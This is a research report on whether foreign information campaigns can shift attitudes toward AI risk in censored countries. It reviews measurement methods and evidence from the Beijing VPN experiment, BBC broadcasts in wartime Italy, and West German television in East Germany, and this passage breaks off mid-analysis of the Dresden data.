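# Can Foreign Persuasion Change Public Attitudes Toward AI in Closed Societies?

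## The question, its parts and how effects are measured

Governments and campaigners have tried for about a century to influence opinion in countries that censor their press, first with leaflets and radio, then television, and lately the internet. AI has given some of them a new reason to try. People who worry about loss-of-control risk, the danger that advanced AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop them, often want an international agreement on AI. Such an agreement would have to include states like China, where the government decides much of what people read. Could information from abroad change what people in such a country think about AI, and would it matter if it did?

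Whether foreign persuasion changes public attitudes is a separate question from whether it changes policy. A foreign documentary could convince millions of viewers in Shanghai without changing Chinese policy. A translated technical paper could convince only twenty scientists and still matter a good deal, because officials ask those scientists for advice. Hardly anyone has tested foreign messages about AI on people in a censored country. Cross-border persuasion is any attempt from outside a country to change what its people believe, want or do, and most of what researchers know about it concerns elections, wars and trust in government.

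### Closed societies

A closed society is a country whose government censors information and punishes open dissent. Some societies are more closed than others, but the usual rankings measure these differences poorly. Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026) ranks Russia 172nd, China 178th and North Korea 179th for press freedom among 180 countries and territories. Freedom House, an American organisation, gives Russia 12, Iran 10 and China 9 out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties in its 2026 edition.

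The differences are much larger than that for someone trying to get a message in. Almost nobody in North Korea can use the global internet, and people caught with foreign films risk severe punishment. China filters foreign websites and platforms, but its people travel, trade and study abroad in large numbers. Before 1989, the East German state ran the press and jailed critics, but most East Germans could watch West German television with an ordinary aerial.

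Russia's internet used to be far more open than China's, and *Towards a Russian Internet?* (D'Ortona, Lehne and Zhuang, 2026) traces how that changed. In 2018 the Russian regulator tried to block the messaging app Telegram. It knocked out millions of Amazon and Google cloud addresses, but Russians went on using Telegram. A 2019 law then made internet providers install filtering devices that the state controls centrally. Within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the government had blocked Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, and today most Russians need a workaround to open Telegram. Iran has gone further. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026) reports that most Iranians had no internet access for about 88 days after the American and Israeli strikes of February 2026. Results from Russia or Iran therefore need a date, because an experiment that worked in Moscow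 in 2015 might be impossible to repeat there now.

The definition concerns information and dissent, so a closed society may still hold elections. Re: Russia reports that V-Dem, a research project that classifies political regimes, counts Russia as an "electoral autocracy".

### Channels and steps

Outsiders have roughly six ways in:

- Broadcasting, such as the American-funded Voice of America and Radio Free Asia. Governments can jam it: Talgatova (2026), in *Information Control in Autocracies*, notes that China has jammed foreign radio and banned the sale of shortwave sets. The sender can also give up. Reporters Without Borders describe closures and suspensions at both stations after deep cuts to the US agency that runs them.
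- Tools that get past censorship, chiefly virtual private networks (VPNs), which route a person's traffic through a server abroad. These open up nearly everything at once, and the user picks what to read.
- Direct messages (emails, texts, adverts) to people who never asked for them.
- Covert accounts, in which the sender poses as a local person or outlet. A campaign built this way is a covert influence operation.
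- Translated expert writing, which few people read, though some of those few advise the government.
- Chatbots, which can answer a person's own arguments in dialogue. Researchers call this conversational persuasion.

However the message is sent, a lot has to go right afterwards. The psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into a series of steps. Rice and Atkin (2009) list thirteen of them in *Public Communication Campaigns*, from exposure, attention and liking through comprehension and attitude change to storing the new view, retrieving it, acting on it and encouraging others to do the same. The Communication Initiative's *Information-Processing Paradigm*, which summarises a twelve-step version, stresses that people must pass every earlier step to reach the next. A shorter chain is enough for most purposes. People have to receive the message, attend to it, believe it, remember it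 and act on it, and then the government has to respond.

Losses multiply along such a chain. Take 1,000 people whom a campaign hopes to win over, with invented but fairly generous shares at every step:

| Step | Share who pass it | People left of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the message | 40% | 400 |
| Attend to it | 60% | 240 |
| Believe it | 40% | 96 |
| Remember it some months later | 50% | 48 |
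| Act on it | 25% | 12 |

The campaign ends with 12 people in 1,000, even though no single step looks hopeless. Doubling the share of people who pass any one step doubles the result. If 80 percent of attentive readers believed the message, up from 40, the campaign would end with 24 people. It would also end with 24 if the message stayed the same but twice as many people received it. Money spent on better wording is therefore often misspent if the main constraint is reach, the share of the intended audience that receives a message and attends to it.

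The arithmetic simplifies real life. The 40 percent share who believe the message could drop as reach grows, because people who go to some trouble to get foreign news are probably readier to believe it than people who have it pushed at them. McGuire's last step can also offset some of the shrinkage, since the twelve convinced people may convince others, though in a country that punishes dissent they may keep quiet.

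Different kinds of censorship interrupt persuasion at different stages. Talgatova uses the political scientist Margaret Roberts's distinction between censorship by fear, friction and flooding. Friction slows or blocks access, so fewer people receive a message. Flooding buries the message under other material, so fewer people pay attention to it. Fear acts mostly at the last stage, when people believe a message but decide not to act on it.

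The government's response differs from the other steps because it does not depend only on the number of people affected. Rice and Atkin treat policymakers as a separate audience from the people whose behaviour a campaign wants to change and the opinion leaders who influence them. That distinction seems right for AI. A programme of translated papers would score very poorly on the table above but could still be the better choice.

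### Why comparing viewers with non-viewers misleads

A survey in a censored city might find that 60 percent of people who follow foreign news think advanced AI could escape human control, against 40 percent of everyone else. Foreign news may have caused none of that 20-point gap, because people choose media that suit their interests and existing views, a habit known as selective exposure. Someone already worried about technology has more reason to look for foreign articles about it. Censorship makes the two groups even harder to compare, because getting past it takes money, skill and often a foreign language, and the people who manage it differ from their neighbours in many other ways too.

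The bias can run in either direction. In *Persuasion*, DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) recount two studies, from 1944 and 1954, that followed American voters through presidential campaigns. Few voters switched parties, and those with the most exposure to the campaigns were, if anything, the least likely to switch. Committed partisans also follow campaigns most closely, so comparing heavy and light followers cannot show whether the campaigns had little effect or the heavy followers were already less likely to switch. For decades, however, scholars took these findings as evidence that the media have "minimal effects".

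Random assignment can show whether a message changed people's opinions. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide who gets a newspaper subscription, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, including their prior opinions, so any later difference between them must come from the subscription or from luck. Where nobody can run such an experiment, researchers look for a natural experiment, in which chance or geography, rather than choice, determines who receives a message. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe one involving Fox News, a conservative American channel that some cable systems added between 1996 and 2000 and others did not. Once the researchers adjusted for other differences between towns, the channel's availability had little to do with local politics. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote in 2000 was about 0.4 percentage points higher where the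 channel was available.

The same survey includes a case closer to this report's question, Russia's 1999 parliamentary elections. Every major television network backed the government's party except NTV, an independent station that only parts of the country could receive. Support for the opposition was about 2.2 points higher in those parts. This is evidence that independent news can change votes under a semi-open government. It is weak evidence of what foreign news can do under a closed one, because NTV was a domestic station and Russia in 1999 had competitive media of a kind it no longer has.

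A natural experiment is reliable only to the extent that chance determines who is exposed. If hills determine who can receive a signal, researchers have to check that people in the valleys were not already different from people elsewhere.

### From a difference to a persuasion rate

In a hypothetical example, a foundation holds a lottery for free VPN access among 2,000 students in a censored city, and half of them win. Six months later, 34 percent of the winners think advanced AI could escape human control, compared with 30 percent of the losers.

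That 4-point difference is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to receive a message, including those who never saw it. This number often matters most to a campaigner because it includes people who ignored the offer.

It does not measure how much the news changed the people who read it. Suppose 50 percent of the winners read foreign news, and 10 percent of the losers did so anyway by other means. The lottery then brought an extra 40 percent of students to the news, and those students must account for the whole 4 points. Dividing the difference in outcome by the difference in exposure gives the instrumental-variable ratio:

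4 points ÷ 0.40 = 10 points

The lottery is the "instrument", something that changes exposure by chance. The ratio is valid only if winning affected opinions solely through reading and if nobody read less because they won. Gratitude to the foreign foundation, for example, would violate the first condition. The ratio also describes only students who read the news because they won, which excludes those who would never read foreign news even for free. When the difference in exposure is tiny, small errors in the outcome become large errors in the ratio. A 1-point gap caused by error, divided by a 2-percentage-point difference in exposure, would look like an effect of 50 points.

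A further correction gives the persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Gentzkow use to compare studies. Some students would have worried about AI without any foreign news, and nobody can convert the converted. So they divide again, by the share not already persuaded:

persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already persuaded

In the lottery, about 29 percent would hold the view if no one read foreign news. This is slightly below the losers' 30 percent because a few losers did read it. That leaves 71 percent to persuade, so the persuasion rate is 10 ÷ 71, or about 14 percent.

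In a 1998 experiment in New Haven, canvassers who knocked on doors raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 percent. They reached only 27 percent of the households on their list, so the effect on people they actually met was about 9 points, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 15.6 percent. The persuasion rates in the two television studies are close, at 11.6 percent for Fox News and 10.2 percent for NTV, even though Fox moved vote share by only 0.4 points and NTV moved it by 2.2. The effect on vote share was smaller for Fox because far fewer people had the chance to be swayed by it.

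A high persuasion rate doesn't necessarily mean a large overall effect. In a hypothetical example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by only one percentage point, but its persuasion rate is 50 percent because only a tenth of voters received it and 80 percent would have voted anyway. When nobody has measured a message's reach, the rate also depends on a guess about it. *Blameocracy* (2025) estimates how the rhetoric of blame in politics affects donations, and gets a persuasion rate of 0.94 percent if everyone in the treated group received the message, and about 9.45 percent if a tenth did. In a closed society, where people have good reason to hide what they read, reach is usually the least certain number in the formula.

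*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) raises a deeper objection. It defines the persuasion rate as the chance that someone who would not have acted without the message acts after getting it, and shows that the usual formula does not in general measure this for any actual population. The formula's common approximation can even exceed 100 percent, and the journal version of the paper adds that it often overstates the true rate. Half of the lottery winners never read the news, and nobody knows how they would have reacted to it. Jun and Lee's bounds put the persuasion rate for all the students anywhere from about 6 to 80 percent. The figure of 14 percent holds for everyone only if the non-readers would have responded like the readers.

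Their own bounds also assume that the message pushes nobody the other way. That assumption is mostly harmless for advertising, but it is close to the main point of dispute about foreign messages, since some researchers expect backlash, a shift of opinion away from what the message argued for. If a broadcast wins over 10 people in 100 and repels 6, the average shows a gain of 4, and the formula does not show that 6 people were repelled.

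Many studies ask for answers on a scale rather than a yes or no, so they report effects in standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers in a group. If people rate the danger of AI from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a message that raises the average from 4.0 to 4.3 has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that effect would move a person from the middle of the group to a rating higher than about 58 percent of the group. The unit lets researchers compare a five-point question in one country with a ten-point question in another, but it depends on how much people already disagree. Where fear or propaganda makes answers more alike and the standard deviation is only 0.75, a shift of 0.15 points also counts as 0.2 standard deviations.

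### What people will not say

All of these calculations assume that people report what they think, but many people in closed societies do not. Out of fear or prudence, they misstate their views in public or to pollsters, which is called preference falsification.

Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, measured a related behaviour, refusal to answer. In November 2023, 5,025 people in Kazakhstan took an online survey. Before the political questions, one randomly assigned group read a reminder that the government might access their online activity, another read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and a control group read neither. The questions were about whether it was justified to protest for political change, to help Russia avoid sanctions, and to invade Ukraine. Even in the control group, 29 to 32 percent chose "prefer not to answer".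 The reminder raised refusals by about 3.3 percentage points on average, mainly on the protest question, and had no effect on refusals for a harmless question about long working hours. The assurance of privacy had no detectable effect, which suggests that promising anonymity may not make respondents more candid.

The reminder mostly affected people who followed foreign media. Their refusal rate rose by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 among the rest, though they were more willing to answer overall. Karpa interprets this as caution among the well informed, but allows that the others may already have been silent. Either way, the result complicates measuring foreign persuasion, because a message from abroad could itself remind people that the state may be watching. A survey taken afterwards might then show no change, or even an apparent backlash, when private opinion had moved as the sender hoped.

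List experiments are one way to measure opinions that people may hide when asked directly. Researchers show half the sample three harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other half sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as that the government is developing AI too fast. If the averages are 1.6 and 1.9, about 30 percent agree with the sensitive statement, though no one has had to say so individually. If only 18 percent agree when asked directly, the 12-point gap is a rough measure of falsification.

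A list experiment is less precise than a direct question. With 1,000 people in each half of the sample and a typical spread in the counts, its margin of error is about 8 points either way, compared with 2 points for a direct question to all 2,000. Persuasion effects are often only a few points, so a list experiment needs a very large sample to detect one. It also fails to hide the views of anyone who agrees with all four statements, because a count of four shows that they agree with the sensitive one.

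Researchers can instead measure what people do. DellaVigna and Gentzkow leave out most research that relies on self-reported attitudes, and the best American turnout studies match households to public voting records. No such record exists for AI in a closed society, where nobody votes on AI policy. Researchers would have to measure smaller acts, such as whether people open another article on the subject, pay to keep a VPN, or give part of their survey fee to a research charity. These acts are harder to fake than an opinion, though a frightened person may avoid them too.

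AI may be an easier subject than most in this respect. D'Ortona and colleagues cite research finding that censors on Chinese social media left up much criticism of the government but removed posts that could lead to collective action. People may speak fairly freely about a worry that machines might escape human control, since that is not a call to protest. A complaint that the national AI programme is reckless is closer to what censors remove, and an appeal from abroad to slow the programme down is closer still.

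### Four views

Researchers and campaigners hold four different views on whether foreign persuasion works. Some think that outside information changes minds once people read it, and their best evidence is an experiment that gave students in Beijing access to the uncensored internet. Others think that foreign media leave a regime untouched or even strengthen it, as West German television may have done in East Germany. A more pessimistic group expects people to distrust messages from abroad, or to resent them and shift their views in the opposite direction. The newest view is that conversational AI makes foreign persuasion stronger than ever, because a chatbot can reply to each person's objections.

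## The view that outside information changes minds once people read it

People who favour international broadcasting and open internet access often argue that a government would hardly spend so much on blocking foreign news if that news could not change minds. In their view, many citizens support the government because censors have hidden the evidence against it, and seeing that evidence will shift their beliefs.

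British propagandists assumed in 1940 that Italians would change their minds if they heard the facts. *War of the Waves* (Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues, 2020) reprints a 1940 directive that called Italians "starved of the truth" and told broadcasters to "first and foremost give them facts". Decades later Hillary Clinton, as US secretary of state, declared American support for "a single Internet where all of humanity has equal access to knowledge". The State Department also funded the Lantern Project, which offers people in censored countries a cheap way to reach blocked sites. Applied to AI, the argument is that people in a censored country would worry more about the risk of losing control of AI if they could read what foreign researchers write about it.

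The argument usually assumes that people will read the material once they can. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested that assumption separately from the claim that reading changes minds, and got very different results for the two.

### The Beijing experiment

In November 2015 the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang recruited undergraduates at two Beijing universities for a study of students' beliefs and attitudes in an age of globalisation. The invitation mentioned neither censorship nor VPNs, so students did not join out of interest in forbidden news. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, a briefing from a Stanford research centre, puts the sample at roughly 1,400 students, about the number who finished the last survey. The full 2018 draft by Chen and Yang lists 1,807 at the start, of whom 1,490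 attended one of China's most selective universities.

Of these, 331 already had a tool for getting past censorship. The researchers followed them for comparison and assigned the other 1,476 at random:

| Group | Students | Free VPN for 18 months | Encouragement to read foreign news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | No | No |
| Encouragement only | 328 | No | Yes |
| Access only | 313 | Yes | No |
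| Access and encouragement | 650 | Yes | Yes |

The VPN, which normally cost $25 a month, was among the best on the Chinese market. It took less than a minute to set up and worked on phones and computers, so slow connections or difficult software could not explain why a student ignored it.

The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, the researchers sent students newsletters that introduced blocked websites and pointed out that foreign and domestic outlets often report sensitive events differently. Over the next two, they ran four quizzes and paid students $2.50 for each correct answer. Students could find the answer within a couple of minutes, but only by visiting the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition, which China blocks. For one quiz, students had to find what share of the country's groundwater was polluted.

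The encouragement-only group received the same material but could not open the sites. Its answers hardly differed from those of the plain control group, which suggests that receiving newsletters from university researchers was not enough to make students more critical or more eager to please.

The VPN's server logged about 1.5 billion clicks, so the researchers did not have to rely on students to remember and honestly report what they read. They told the students about the logging and linked the records to ID numbers instead of names. About 77 percent of the men and 62 percent of the women used the tool to look at pornography at least once, so the logging does not seem to have made them avoid sites they might want to keep private. However, the logs cover only websites hosted abroad and students who switched on the free VPN, and encryption hid what anyone read or watched inside Google, YouTube,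 Facebook and Twitter.

Surveys after 6 and 18 months measured knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans. About a quarter of the students had dropped out of the study by the 18-month survey, at similar rates in every group.

### Access and demand

Free access alone did very little. Only 55 percent of the access-only group activated the VPN, despite repeated reminders, and about a quarter of those then barely used it. Fewer than 5 percent of the active users visited foreign news sites more than twice a week. Multiplying these shares gives at most about 2 regular readers of foreign news for every 100 students who received a free, fast, uncensored connection.

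The researchers had also given 100 randomly chosen students a premium account on Youku, a Chinese video service, and 86 percent activated it within a week, so unread emails are not a good explanation. Active VPN users also did not find the foreign internet dull. They spent 79 minutes a day on it, mostly on things other than news, and their top sites were Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

Being able to open a foreign news site is different from wanting to. In the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019), Yang, who grew up in China, suggests that a generation raised on a blocked internet has little reason to look elsewhere because domestic substitutes suit it well enough.

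Fear could also keep students away, but the quizzes suggest that it was not the main obstacle. The newsletters alone produced no visible reading. Once the quizzes offered $2.50 a time, encouraged students who had activated the VPN went from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Someone who truly feared the police would presumably want more than $2.50 to take the risk. Chen and Yang explain in an earlier draft that no Chinese law explicitly regulated VPN use when the experiment began, and that nobody had faced charges merely for browsing blocked sites, although people who spread blocked material to large audiences had.

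The students kept reading after the payments stopped in March 2016. Over the following year, those with access and encouragement spent 3.4 more minutes a week on the *New York Times* than those with access alone, counting students who never activated the VPN as zero. For comparison, American subscribers averaged only about 13 minutes. The students also read more Wikipedia, and they seem to have looked for what censors had removed. Their reading time rose 157 percent above its average in the week of the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, and 180 percent when Donald Trump spoke by phone with Taiwan's president.

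They also became willing to spend about a third more on a VPN. When the free subscription ran out, 23 percent paid about $21.50 to renew it for three months, and 52 percent either renewed or said they would buy another tool. Not all of this demand was for news, because about 21 percent of the access-only group also intended to keep their access.

Eighteen months of the VPN had a list price of $450 per student, but on its own it led almost no students to read outside information. The quizzes cost at most $10 per student.

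### What reading changed

The students who read outside information changed their minds on many subjects. Chen and Yang asked students seven questions about recent events that domestic media had not reported. Those with access and encouragement got 0.9 more right than the others. They were also 42 percent more likely to have heard of protests in Greater China over the previous decade, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. Chen and Yang also asked about an invented "Tomorrow Revolution" to catch bluffing, and almost no one claimed to have heard of it.

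Foreign news made students more pessimistic about China's economy, but it did not always make their beliefs more accurate. The researchers paid for accurate forecasts, so students gained nothing by merely sounding critical. Students with both access and encouragement predicted that China's economy would grow by 5.9 percent in 2017, about 0.9 points below what the other students expected and below the government's target of 6.5 percent. They expected the Shanghai stock index to end the year at about 3,046, some 317 points lower than the others did. It closed at 3,307, so the extra reading had made them slightly too pessimistic. They also became too optimistic about American growth.

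Trust in China's central government was 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, a drop of about a fifth. Ratings of the government's economic and political performance each fell by more than a point. Students became more likely to want fundamental change in both the economic and political systems, and their trust in the American and Japanese governments rose.

On all outcomes combined, the median student with access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile of all participants to the 55th or 56th, depending on the version of the paper. This probably understates the change, because these students made up over a third of participants and so were ranked partly against each other as they rose together.

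The effect looks larger when measured by the persuasion rate, which had a median of 44.8 percent across the outcomes. This suggests that, on a typical question, nearly half of the students who could have changed their view did so because they used the uncensored internet. Chen and Yang describe the rate as considerably larger than those found for media in democracies and similar to those found in authoritarian countries. The comparison is loose because the studies of Fox News and Russian television measured votes, which are probably harder to shift than survey answers.

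Students who started out knowing less, or thinking better of the government, changed more than the rest. So did students from poorer families and those whose parents were not Communist Party members. This gives some support to the view that facts persuade, because if foreign news only confirmed the opinions of existing critics, one would expect the opposite. Chen and Yang advise caution because they tested many subgroups at once. They also could not rule out a brief backlash that had faded before the surveys.

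Behaviour changed much less than opinion. Students reported discussing politics more often, but no more of them took part in protests or voted for local representatives. The largest shift was in plans to leave. About 21 percent of unexposed students planned to apply to graduate schools abroad, and access with encouragement raised that share by 13.5 percentage points. If foreign information about AI had the same effect, some of the people it worried most would leave the country whose policy they wanted to change.

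### Why censorship can survive open access

Chen and Yang explain the low demand with a model called a one-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A student chooses between domestic news, whose quality they know, and a foreign outlet, whose quality they can learn only by reading it.

As an invented example of the trap, suppose reading the foreign outlet takes a student 3 units of effort. The student expects only 2 units of value, although the true value is 5, and so never reads it or discovers the mistake. A quiz prize worth 2 units raises the expected value to 4, which makes reading worthwhile. The student then learns that the outlet is worth 5 and keeps reading after the prize ends.

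The survey answers fit this account. The researchers asked how much more a person would learn from foreign coverage after reading a domestic report on the same story. Students without access still expected to learn little more, while encouraged students with access raised their estimates. Habit could also have kept students reading, and the experiment cannot fully separate habit from learning, but habit alone would not obviously improve their opinion of an outlet's reporting.

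Word of mouth might make up for low demand if a few readers could inform everyone else. Researchers were able to measure this among students in Beijing, who live four to a room. When one student had learned of a sensitive event from foreign news, a roommate without access became about 12 percentage points more likely to know of it. Neutral information spread at close to the same rate among Harvard students in an earlier study, so the Beijing students do not seem to have been unusually quiet about political news. The effects on roommates' attitudes were mixed.

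The information spread little overall for two reasons. Students who already had VPNs tended to live together, so much of what they shared went to roommates who already knew it. And a person who has never heard of an event cannot ask about it, so the informed roommate has to bring it up.

Chen and Yang then simulated how many students would know about the Panama Papers leak if every student received what their volunteers had received. Free access alone would raise the share by only 3 percentage points. Adding encouragement would raise it another 30 points, to 98 percent, with roommates contributing about half of the gain. The share would stay above 90 percent even if students then had to pay for their own VPNs.

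The authors therefore think that China can let businesses and determined individuals through its firewall, because most people will not bother to follow. For the same reason, they think the system is fragile, since anything that raised demand widely would be hard to reverse.

The first of those conclusions is better supported than the second. The Panama Papers were unusually easy to spread: 56 percent of students with neither treatment nor a treated roommate already knew about them, and one treated roommate raised that to 78 percent. Other stories spread less easily. The simulation also assumes that 72 percent of the newly exposed students would keep paying, which presumably includes stated plans, since only 23 percent of the encouraged group renewed on the spot. Most importantly, it holds the government's behaviour fixed. If a foreign foundation paid every student in Beijing to read the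 *New York Times*, the government would soon block its quizzes, and Chen and Yang expect that access on such a scale would provoke a crackdown.

### How far the Beijing result carries

The students at this liberal, highly selective university were curious and good with technology, which may have made the effects larger than they would be among other Chinese citizens, but they were also well off and fairly well informed already, which may have made the effects smaller. Poorer and less informed students responded more strongly, which hints that wealth and prior knowledge do weaken the effects, though even the poorest student at a top university differs greatly from a factory worker in Henan. This bias matters less than usual for AI policy, because some of these students will become the engineers and officials whose views count.

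An extra 3.4 minutes of reading a week for a year is only about three hours, so it is a little odd that trust in the central government fell by a fifth. Perhaps a few shocking stories caused most of the change, or students learned that their own media had been hiding things and lowered their opinion of everything else. They may also have read more political material on social media, where the researchers could not see it. Or the students, whom the researchers had paid to read an American newspaper, may have guessed what sort of answers the researchers found interesting. The encouragement-only group offers some protection against this and the paid forecasts offer more, but neither covers the questions about trust.

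Students deliberately hiding their views was probably not a large problem. Before the main experiment, the researchers used a list experiment, which hides individual answers, to estimate how many students completely trusted the central government. About 70 percent did not, compared with 69 percent when asked directly. But a list experiment of this size could easily miss a gap of several points, and students in 2015 may have felt freer to answer than students do today.

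The date also matters for access, because the experiment ran from late 2015 to early 2017, when VPNs were cheap and the authorities mostly left individual users alone. Even then, political pressure forced Chen and Yang to cut short recruitment at the second university. China's Cybersecurity Law, passed in late 2016, already pointed towards tighter control of VPNs. The finding that reading changes beliefs could well hold under stricter controls, but $2.50 might no longer be enough to get people to read.

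The study included no questions about AI, but its news quizzes give the best indication of how the result would transfer. Students who read foreign news learned about events that domestic media had suppressed, but learned nothing extra about events that domestic media had covered. If Chinese outlets already report that some scientists fear losing control of advanced AI, access to foreign articles making the same point should change little. Foreign reporting on something that censors had removed, such as a serious accident at a Chinese AI company, could have a much larger effect. The students' increased trust in the American government might matter too, since an agreement on AI would require each country to believe that the other will keep its word. But that increase was a side effect of general news reading, and a campaign about AI risk might not reproduce it.

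The experiment also doesn't show what happens when people use foreign media mainly for fun. East Germans watched Western television this way, apparently without turning against their government. The students in Beijing who were given only VPN access and used it also spent almost none of that time on foreign news sites.

### The BBC in occupied Italy

Plans and survey answers are weak evidence about action, but researchers could measure what people did in wartime Italy. From September 1943, German forces and Italian fascists held the north and centre of the country, and partisan brigades fought them. The BBC's Italian service, known as Radio Londra, broadcast for more than four hours a day. It mixed accurate war news with propaganda and coded messages for the partisans. For example, "The hen laid an egg" could mean that a weapons drop was coming.

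Listening was illegal, and a 1941 law set a penalty of two months in jail and a fine. Many people listened anyway. In a survey in Sicily in autumn 1943, 61 percent of respondents said they tuned in, on average 18 times a month. The Allies had just captured the island and commissioned the survey, so some respondents may have overstated their listening to please them.

Comparing towns with good and bad reception would have been misleading, because northern towns were closer to the British transmitters and differed from southern ones in many other ways. Gagliarducci and colleagues instead used sunspots as a natural experiment. At night the BBC's signal reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere. Sunspots disturb that layer, so reception varied from month to month, and by different amounts in different towns, for reasons unrelated to the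 war. The BBC could not predict these changes. The researchers used broadcast-planning software to reconstruct the signal in 5,873 municipalities between October 1943 and May 1945. They then compared each municipality with itself in other months, after removing changes common to all municipalities.

No record of partisan attacks exists for each town and month, so the researchers counted violent episodes in which Germans or fascists responded to resistance, using an atlas compiled by Italian and German historians. In an average month there was about one such episode for every 20 municipalities. A signal stronger by one standard deviation added about three more, or three times the average. A statistical model better suited to rare events gave an increase of almost twice the average. To check whether the result could be due to chance, the researchers replaced the wartime signal with signals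 simulated from sunspot records of later decades. They did this 1,000 times and almost never found an effect as large.

These multiples make the effect sound larger than it would have been in most towns. The standard deviation measures the spread in reception across all towns and months, and much of that spread comes from distance and season, which the method removes. The changes in reception used to estimate the effect were smaller, so few towns would have seen violence quadruple because of sunspots.

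Persuasion does not seem to explain why the broadcasts had an effect. Resistance in a given month depended on BBC reception only in that month and the one before. If the BBC had gradually turned Italians against the regime, good reception in the spring should also have produced more resistance in the summer. The effect was strongest close to the liberation of each area, when partisans could best help the advancing armies. It was weaker where the Allies were bombing German targets, presumably because the BBC had warned partisans to stay away. Allied stations inside Italy that carried only propaganda had little detectable effect. Towns with better BBC reception also did not vote differently after the war, although that comparison is less reliable because it does not use the sunspot design.

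The BBC gave people who were already willing to fight information they could use at once. This was a much narrower success than the 1940 directive called for, and it led to civilian deaths. Relative to their averages, episodes that killed civilians rose more than twice as much as episodes that killed partisans, because German units took revenge on whoever was nearby.

Such action is more likely under occupation than under settled rule. Many Italians saw the Germans as foreign invaders, armed groups already existed, and a friendly army was a few months' march away. A person who resisted in 1944 could reasonably expect the regime to be gone by the following year, while nobody in Beijing in 2016 had reason to expect the same. Britain was also an unusual sender because it was itself invading Italy. Lo Biundo (2015), in *Voices of Occupiers/Liberators*, credits Radio Londra with raising civilian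 morale but describes the role of British propaganda in Italy as ambiguous for that reason.

AI has no partisans to supply, but some researchers in closed societies already worry about losing control of advanced systems. A foreign group could send them test methods, incident reports or draft safety standards, which they could use without needing to be persuaded first. The Italian evidence gives some support for this kind of help, but very little for the idea that broadcasting warnings to the whole population would move people to act.

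## The view that foreign media leave a regime stronger or untouched

In the 1980s most East Germans could watch television from West Germany, a freer and much richer country whose people spoke the same language. In November 1989 the Berlin Wall opened, and less than a year later East Germany ceased to exist. Many people concluded that years of Western television had helped cause this.

Buhl (1990), a West German newspaper editor writing a few months after the Wall opened, called the Western broadcasts "a beacon of truth and freedom". According to Buhl, border guards at Bornholmer Street in Berlin held back an impatient crowd on the night of 9 November until a Western television crew switched on its lights. In Time, the historian Mary Sarotte describes a march in Leipzig a month earlier, which dissidents secretly filmed. They smuggled the cassette to West German stations so that people across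 East Germany could see the security forces back down.

Many scholars agreed that Western media helped undermine communist rule. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) cites several of them, including one who judged that Western messages had made democracy in East Germany "unavoidable". American governments had long run radio stations for foreign audiences on the same theory, and in 2008 the United States still spent almost $700 million on broadcasting to other countries.

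The evidence for this belief was thin. The best survey available to Buhl was by Kurt Hesse, who interviewed 205 East Germans in a West German refugee camp in August 1985. He found that 82 percent had watched Western television regularly and 80 percent thought it more credible than East German television. But they had just left the country, so they were hardly typical viewers. The timing also fits the belief poorly. Marvin Kalb points out in his introduction to Buhl's paper that East Germans had been getting Western news since the early 1970s but did not move decisively against their government until late 1989.

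Buhl mentions in passing that East Germany's rulers were left hoping foreign media would have a "Soma effect", named after the drug that keeps people docile in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Buhl thought the revolution had proved this hope an illusion, but Kern and Hainmueller's results suggest that the rulers may have been partly right.

### The Dresden comparison

Hills and distance kept West German television out of most of the Dresden district, in the south-east of East Germany. East Germans called the area "the valley of the unsuspecting". Young people there grew up under the same government as other East Germans but mostly without Western television, so comparing the two groups provides a natural experiment.

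The data came from the East German state's Central Institute for Youth Research, which ran several hundred surveys of students, apprentices and young workers between 1966 and 1990. Party officials approved every questionnaire, and the authorities kept most of the results secret. To encourage honest answers, the researchers handed out unmarked forms to whole groups, such as a lecture class, and collected them in a sealed urn.

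Kern and Hainmueller used a survey of 3,564 people from eight districts, whose average age was 23. It ran from November 1988 to February 1989, when almost nobody expected the government to fall. About a third of respondents disagreed that the state exercised power in ways consistent with their views, so the answers were not uniformly loyal.

Comparing viewers of Western television with non-viewers shows almost no difference in support for the regime. Kern and Hainmueller instead used residence outside the Dresden district as an instrument for watching it. Their estimates apply to the about 62 percent of the sample who would watch Western television if they could receive it and would not otherwise.

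| Statement | Effect of watching, on a scale from 1 to 4 | Approximate effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Feels closely attached to East Germany | +0.22 to +0.26 | 0.3 |
| Political power is exercised in line with own views | +0.16 to +0.19 | 0.2 |
| Is convinced of the Marxist-Leninist worldview | +0.15 to +0.21 | 0.2 |

The ranges reflect different adjustments for factors such as age, education and parents' occupations. Kern and Hainmueller describe the effects as increases of 11 to 15 percent, but those percentages depend on whether the lowest answer on the attitude scale is scored 0 or 1. The standard deviations, calculated here from the spread of answers, are easier to interpret. The effects are modest, and all favour the regime.

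The ratio for attachment to East Germany breaks down as follows. Outside the Dresden district, 98 percent of those who answered the question watched Western television at least occasionally. Inside it, 32 percent did. The difference in exposure was therefore 66 percentage points. The unadjusted estimate of 0.217 implies that people outside the district scored about 0.143 points higher on attachment:

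0.143 points ÷ 0.66 = 0.217 points

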